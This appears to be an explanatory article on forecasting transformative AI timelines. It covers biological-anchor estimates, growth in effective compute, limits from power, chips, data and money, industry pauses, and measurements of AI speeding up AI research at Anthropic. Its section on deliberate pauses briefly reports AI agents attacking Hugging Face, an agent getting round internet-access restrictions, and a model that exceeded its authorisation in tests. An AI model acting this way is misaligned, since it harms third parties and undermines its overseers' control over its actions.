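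H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is one word for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for a model that learns to run a company. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called H her largest source of uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the medium range is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. With that value, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³³ FLOP. Her median for this anchor, after she moved probability away from the lowest totals, was about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

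### Turning FLOP into a year

To turn a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP into a date, a forecaster has to assume three rates of change. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the medium-horizon anchor's requirement every two years, that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so the largest run that year would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

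By 2025, five years of better algorithms would have cut the requirement to 5.3 × 10³³ FLOP. That is 13 million times what a developer could afford, a gap of 23.7 doublings. Better algorithms close 0.5 doublings a year, falling computing prices 0.4, and rising spending 0.5, for a total of 1.4. At that rate, the gap closes in 17 years, or about 2042.

The full model gives a slightly later date because it caps spending and algorithmic progress. Spending can't exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and on this anchor algorithms can improve at most a thousandfold over their 2020 level. If we apply both as hard limits, the date moves to about 2044.

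At these rates, making the computing requirement ten times larger delays the date by 2.4 years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed, F, shifts the date more, because a faster brain also implies a larger network, which needs more data. With α at 0.8, that error changes the estimate of training compute by a factor of 63 and the date by more than four years.

Epoch AI reports that the model, averaged over all the anchors, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

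Part of the change came from correcting her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. That correction alone moves the worked date from 2042 to about 2039. But the reason she listed first was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Such a model could be smaller, and it could learn from quick feedback, such as whether its code runs. Her two medians are therefore dates for somewhat different events.

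### Effective compute, and the input that went wrong

An algorithm that needs a third as much computing for the same result is worth as much to a developer as three times the hardware. Forecasters combine the two gains in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020. By 2025 it has risen 243-fold, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. A developer using 2020 algorithms would have needed that much computing to get the same model.

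The efficiency rate turned out to be the weakest part of Cotra's model. In the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander traces the rate mainly to a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because thousands of researchers had competed directly on image classification, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

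For frontier language models, Alexander uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 3x a year. Other published estimates are about 6x, and between 16x and 60x. Here is the worked date at each rate, with Cotra's price and spending assumptions unchanged and no ceilings:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Year the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| 1.4x (Cotra) | 2042 |
| 1.7x (Hernandez and Brown) | 2039 |
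| 3x | 2032 |
| 6x | 2029 |
| 16x | 2026 |
| 60x | before 2025 |

Cotra's caution about the AlexNet result added only three years to her forecast, and relying on image classifiers in the first place added another seven. Her ceiling on algorithmic improvement mattered just as much, although it has attracted less attention. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they reach her thousandfold ceiling by 2026, and the forecast returns to 2044.

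The last two rows can't be right as forecasts. At 60x a year, a billion-dollar training run in 2025 would have had ten times the computing this anchor requires. Either the anchor is far too low, or 60x is the wrong rate for the first AGI. The second explanation is at least partly true, because the highest estimates measure how quickly the computing needed to match an existing score falls. Developers trying to match a score can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, but whoever builds the first AGI will have no stronger model to learn from.

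The rest of the model was more accurate. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. The forecasts put growth in effective compute at 3.6x a year, but it was 10.7x. Over five years, those rates multiply effective compute by about 600 and 140,000 respectively. Efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the yearly error, on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the earlier models had ignored. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. When Crox reran the successor model with Epoch AI's numbers, it forecast AGI in 2030.

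Alexander observes that 2030 matches current opinion. Agreement between forecasts can't show that the model is right while AGI has yet to arrive, but it does show how much depended on one number. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Alexander credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research with pointing out, well before the error was obvious, that the model was overconfident because it treated efficiency and price trends as single values instead of ranges.

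### Whether the brain tells engineers anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argued that a brain and an AI use computing in such different ways that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the amount of computing AGI needs depends on its design, and a new design could reduce it by an amount that no smooth trend would predict. The dispute mattered because Open Philanthropy's view of the date affected what the AI safety field worked on. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) noted that Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably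 most of the money in the field.

The comparison with watts is only partly fair, because more training compute has improved AI systems fairly predictably for over a decade, while more electricity doesn't make a program cleverer. Epoch AI adds that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing to run them. Yudkowsky's criticism of the anchors themselves is stronger, because the success of larger models doesn't show that the amount needed for AGI is near 10³⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁸.

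Defenders of the method mostly used it to set a rough upper limit on when AGI would arrive. They reasoned that training one enormous network is a brute-force route to AGI, so AGI should arrive by roughly the year that becomes affordable, and sooner if there is a cleverer route. Cotra thought her model gave too little probability to the later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the method was still useful for ruling out extreme views.

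Even the upper limit may be too low, because repeating evolution would require simulating a world for the creatures to evolve in as well as their nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, casts doubt on the assumption that simulating this world would take little computing, and notes that Cotra called this only likely. If simulating the weather, food and predators takes more computing than simulating the worms, 10⁴¹ FLOP isn't enough.

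In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making their networks too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this reduced the computing needed to train a good model, but Cotra counted the finding as a reason to expect AGI later. Her method sets the network's size by reference to the brain, and the finding implied that a network of that size needed more data than previously thought. One reader replied that a way to build AI with less computing should bring AGI closer. The reader was right, unless there is good reason to think that AGI has to be as large as a brain.

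Yudkowsky also expected AGI before 2050 because either existing methods would get there quickly or people would have decades to find better ones. Alexander thinks this reasoning is sound, although no new design has replaced deep learning. The nearest thing to one is the models that reason at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, but he considers them too small a change to count. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that progress in design could make the forecast wrong, though this progress has been gradual enough to measure, as Cotra expected.

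With this many adjustable inputs, a forecaster can also drift towards a date that colleagues would find respectable. Cotra acknowledged pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to change her forecast slowly. But most of her friends expected AGI soon, and she heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

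### Anchors without biology

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate training compute without reference to brains. Their "direct approach" estimates how much training a model needs before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's over a given length. They reasoned that if a model can write a whole scientific paper that a careful reader can't tell from a scientist's, it can probably do much of a scientist's work.

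The calculation uses the error a language model makes when it predicts text. Some of that error is unavoidable, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The rest, the excess error, measures how much evidence each word gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. If the excess error halves, the judge needs twice as many words to reach the same confidence. On the curve DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, excess error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Passing for human over a text ten times as long therefore takes about three million times the training compute.

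An ideal judge would need about nine tokens, or word fragments, of Chinchilla's output to reach nine-to-one odds that a human hadn't written it. Real readers are much less perceptive, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how much more text a person needs than an ideal judge. If people need 100 times as much text instead of 10 times, the estimate of the computing required falls by another factor of three million. Their approach relies on an uncertain fact about readers instead of one about worms and neurons, and the range of answers is hardly narrower.

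It probably also sets the bar too high, since a model can do a scientist's work without sounding like a scientist. And it doesn't capture the more recent gains from trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which can make a model far more capable without making its prose any harder to detect.

Cotra's 2020 model and the direct approach are now mostly of historical interest, but their structure has survived. When Cotra released her model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, one reviewer urged everyone to derive their dates from some version of it, reasoning that anyone who disagreed with an input could change it. The AI Futures Project did something close to this. Its original model kept effective compute, but according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it estimated how much of it an Automated Coder needs from METR's time horizons instead of from the brain.

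Alexander also uses time horizons to judge the old anchors. He argues that Cotra's shortest horizon has been ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and AGI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon, H, is the wait for feedback during training, whereas METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, which gives almost immediate feedback, now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that quick feedback can produce more capable models than Cotra expected in 2020.

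A rough calculation illustrates the newer anchor. Suppose the 80% time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 10.7x a year. Each doubling then takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute. Month-long tasks are 5.4 doublings beyond Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, so reaching them would take about 70 times the effective compute behind that model. This calculation simplifies by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute.

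At 10.7x a year, developers would reach that level in under two years, which is also what the time-horizon trend alone implies. If growth fell to the 3.6x a year that the older models expected, it would take more than three years. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less, because a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about one year at 10.7x a year, compared with 2.4 years in Cotra's forecast.

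## How fast computing power can grow, and what could slow it

Effective compute is growing by 10.7x a year, so a forecast depends less on exactly how much compute AGI needs than on how long this growth can last. Some of this growth comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from training for longer on more and better chips, which require manufacturing capacity, electricity and money.

### How fast the inputs are growing

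Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, or 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The trend is less certain after that. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, and no reliable public figure exists for the training compute of the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Claude Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about half what a year of 5x growth from Grok 4 would give. 80,000 Hours also thinks that pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, has grown more slowly recently because developers found better uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where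 have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

Data centres are easier to track than training runs because they show up in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites and from its *AI data centers*, *AI scaling* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

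| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 3.3x |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 2.3x |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5x |
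| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7x |

The computing power used in training runs has grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. This was possible partly because the runs got longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. A developer that trains for more than a year misses the better algorithms that appear in the meantime.

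The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of it. If two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total.

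### The distance to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that training runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be technically possible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate does not account for whether anyone would pay for a run that large.

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a factor of 400 short. The time needed to close the gap is

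years = log(400) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Counting from the middle of 2025:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3.7 | early 2029 |
| 4x | 4.3 | late 2029 |
| 3x | 5.5 | end of 2030 |
| 2x | 8.6 | early 2034 |
| 1.5x | 14.8 | 2040 |

If computing power grows by 3x or more, the exact rate changes the forecast date by less than two years. A slowdown from 3x to 1.5x would change the date far more, and several of the limits below would leave growth in that range.

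Epoch AI estimated separately how large a run each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Electric power

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 6 gigawatts of power. All American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts at the time. The estimate was scaled up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so that run required 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that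 efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit, and thought a single campus might have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Construction has since moved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that several sites would pass 1 gigawatt during 2026, between one and 3.6 years after building began. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow from 1 gigawatt to 6 in just over two years. A developer could also split a training run between sites, and Epoch AI's best guess was that such a run could have 8 gigawatts by 2030.

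80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales hold at today's level, so another tenfold increase after that would need 40% or more. Utilities can't build that many power plants quickly, though developers can afford to pay well above the usual price for power. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even tripling the whole operating bill would add less than $2 billion a year.

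### Chips and memory

Jaeho Lee estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which had about 370,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. At the same efficiency, completing the 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months would take about 27 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025. Training with lower-precision arithmetic might halve the number needed.

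The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres is Meta's Hyperion, which should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, so the record for a single site doubles every ten months under these plans. As of June 2026, the list showed no new record between July 2026 and October 2027. Builders may yet announce sites that fill the gap, since some go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the record grew from Hyperion's level at the faster rate of one doubling every seven months, one site could reach 27 million in the autumn of 2029.

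The main uncertainty about the world's supply of computing power is how fast it can grow once AI chips can't take factory capacity from other products. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips. It used to devote most of its most advanced production to phones, so it could make many more AI chips without building many new factories. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI already takes about half of that production. Once AI takes all of it, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow about 1.5x a year.

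That would be a severe slowdown, but it assumes trillions of dollars in AI revenue wouldn't lead ASML and its suppliers to expand faster. There is no clear sign of such a slowdown yet. Growth in the computing power of chips sold fell from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x, and Epoch AI says any further slowing isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled its shipments of the chips it makes with Google, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A war over Taiwan could set the chip supply back by years.

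Memory is becoming a larger constraint on the growth of computing power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data to their processors fast enough, and it now accounts for 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory limits both how large a model can be and how many copies of it can run. Epoch AI estimated in October that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

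### Data and reinforcement learning

Larger models need more training data. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, counting images, video and audio. The web has about 500 trillion words of unique text, much of it poor quality. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that a typical large model of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data it could use.

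Since 2024, developers have partly worked around the shortage of training data by using reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer trains it on the attempts that succeed, so the model produces its own data. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the shortage. That seems right for mathematics and code, but less so for work that is hard to score.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that models need much more computing to learn through reinforcement learning than by predicting text. After working through a long problem, a model may learn only whether its final answer was right, so it gets far less information for the same amount of computing. Ord adds that much of the improvement comes from longer thinking, which makes the model cost more to run. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

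Epoch AI has replied that the running cost is a temporary burden, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. Its newer data supports this, showing that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the underlying computing power grew only 2.6x. Ord's point about training is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could scale it up very fast, but 80,000 Hours says that it now uses most of that compute. From now on, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

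### Delays within a training run

More chips do not always make a training run faster. A network processes data in layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. After each batch of data, the chips must also combine their results before they can start on the next. Developers can use larger batches to keep more chips working at once, but beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch improves the model little. Very large models therefore need a long series of steps that cannot run in parallel.

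These delays are unlikely to matter before the other limits do. Epoch AI estimated that, with 2024's methods, they would cap a run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times more than the 2030 run needs. Splitting a run between distant sites also requires fast connections, but Epoch AI expected enough bandwidth to support at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Money

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts, which would cost about $230 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. The run would account for only a fraction of that, because the developer would use the site for other work afterward, but somebody has to pay for the building and chips in advance. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

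Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined the financing of one of Anthropic's projects. Anthropic announced the project in November 2025, when its revenue was running at under $9 billion a year, and lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion is for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no such backing and its lenders get their money back last.

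Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the deal is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that financing would hold up in a downturn, because Broadcom and Google, which backs the loans for the buildings, both profit from selling AI hardware. A fall in demand would cut their income just as the guarantees came due.

AI investment is also becoming large relative to the whole economy. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said even this wouldn't meet demand. By the third quarter, those companies were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't increase their share of the world's chips, 4x annual growth in their computing power would require total AI investment to more than double every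 year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Revenue might pay for some of the investment. Frontier AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, and if that keeps tripling annually, it will approach $10 trillion around 2030.

### Why the yearly chance of AGI may fall after 2030

Most of these limits allow a few more years of fast growth but very little after that. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that the trends can feasibly continue until the end of the decade, and 80,000 Hours expects them to continue until at least 2028 and run into bottlenecks soon after. 80,000 Hours therefore says AGI will probably arrive by about 2030 or else progress will slow a lot.

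Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much training compute AGI needs, and thinks each tenfold increase has a 12% chance of producing it. If compute grows 5x a year, it covers 0.7 of a tenfold increase every year, so the yearly chance of AGI is about 8%. If it grows 1.5x a year, it covers only 0.18, and the chance falls to 2%. The chance falls because developers reach new levels of compute more slowly, even though AGI is no harder to build. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and the research workforce can't keep doubling. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years.

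METR's Joel Becker, with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, applied similar reasoning to time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. When they used OpenAI's projections of its compute, some milestones came years later than they would if the trend continued.

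The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends heavily on when it happens. As a rough estimate, if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months while compute grows 5x a year, it would double about every 16 months if compute grew 1.5x a year. On the current trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in early 2028, probably before any such slowdown. Going from one month to ten years of work takes 6.9 more doublings, or a little over two years at the present pace and about nine at the slower one. The limits on compute therefore matter mainly to forecasters who think AGI requires years-long projects rather than just month-long tasks. This estimate leaves out the possibility that AI takes over AI research and keeps progress going without more chips.

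80,000 Hours considers it quite likely that transformative AI will arrive in the early 2030s, so "by 2030 or much later" is too simple a forecast. It gives very rough odds of 40% that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% that it takes longer but comes before 2036, and 30% for everything else. It adds that any of these figures could move by 25 points from one day to the next. A gradual slowdown would lower the chance of AGI arriving in each later year, but it could still arrive in any of them.

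### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to slow down. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement-learning training meant for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

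Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more general slowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls and outside auditors.

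A pause of a few weeks at one company hardly affects a forecast that is uncertain by decades. A long pause across the industry would push the forecast date back, though perhaps by less than the length of the pause. If builders kept installing chips at the 2025 rate during a six-month pause, the world would have about 1.7 times as much computing power by the end, and developers could make up some of the lost time. They could not do so this way if the pause also stopped construction.

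Forecasts differ in how they treat a possible pause. The odds from 80,000 Hours apply "absent a major pause", and Lifland and colleagues attach a similar condition to their forecast for 2027. To turn such a figure into an overall chance, a reader has to estimate how likely a pause is. If there is a 25% chance of a pause long enough to rule out the fast scenario, the 40% becomes 30%. If a pause is equally likely but would only halve the chance of that scenario, the 40% becomes 35%. Two forecasters could agree about chips, power and algorithms and still publish figures that far apart, so a forecast that doesn't say whether it assumes no pause is hard to compare with others.

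## How AI that speeds up AI research changes the date

Better algorithms get more capability out of the chips a company already owns, so AI that does AI research could keep progress going even if chips, power or money run short. The process could also reinforce itself, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. A forecaster needs to know how much AI already speeds up its own development and whether that speed-up will grow. On 5 November 2026 METR published evidence on this from inside Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates earlier.

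### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable model supplies more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, which also includes running experiments. More effort produces a more capable model.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Let A be the level of its software, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the computing power. The same machines can then run twice as many AI researchers, which means that research labour grows in proportion to A. Let r be the number of times A doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The result is

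growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

A larger workforce speeds research up, but each further improvement is harder to find. If r is 1, these effects cancel and A doubles at a steady pace. If r is 2, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by the square root of 2, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

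| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Years for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Years for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.9 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.5 | over 500 |

An intelligence explosion without extra hardware therefore needs r to be above 1. Nobody has measured r well enough to know whether it is, and Davidson thinks either is possible. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR described a paper that models the same question, whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

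The need for experiments makes the condition harder to meet. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the labour raises progress by only 46%. The loop would then slow down unless software doubled at least 1.8 times (1 ÷ 0.55) for every doubling of total effort.

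Even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating, Davidson expects AI progress to become much faster once AI does all the research, because the workforce would suddenly be far larger. With a weak loop, the pace would then level off or decline.

### What AI companies measure

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic added that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it reflects the quantity of code and not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) still infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided that the new code is as good as the old and doesn't use more lines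 for the same job. Others at METR disagree with this inference.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data and found that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

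Such an extrapolation depends heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-curve through the same points reaches 90% a year earlier. Even at 100%, Anthropic would still need its researchers to supervise.

Staff surveys give the highest estimates of how much AI speeds up work, but they are the least trustworthy. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers thought the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for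 relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, code counts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to models.

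The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the rest of the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

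The estimate depends on models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7x in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

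*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. If part of the speed-up came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as the Mythos Preview scores suggested, that part may not last.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Staff said AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees reported working 12 times as fast with the newest internal model, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months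 before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up each person's tasks is not the same as speeding up the company.

METR found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. It also says its overall estimate could be wrong in either direction. The acceleration may look too large because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The estimate could instead be too low because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and AECI has at times understated how much a model's practical usefulness improved.

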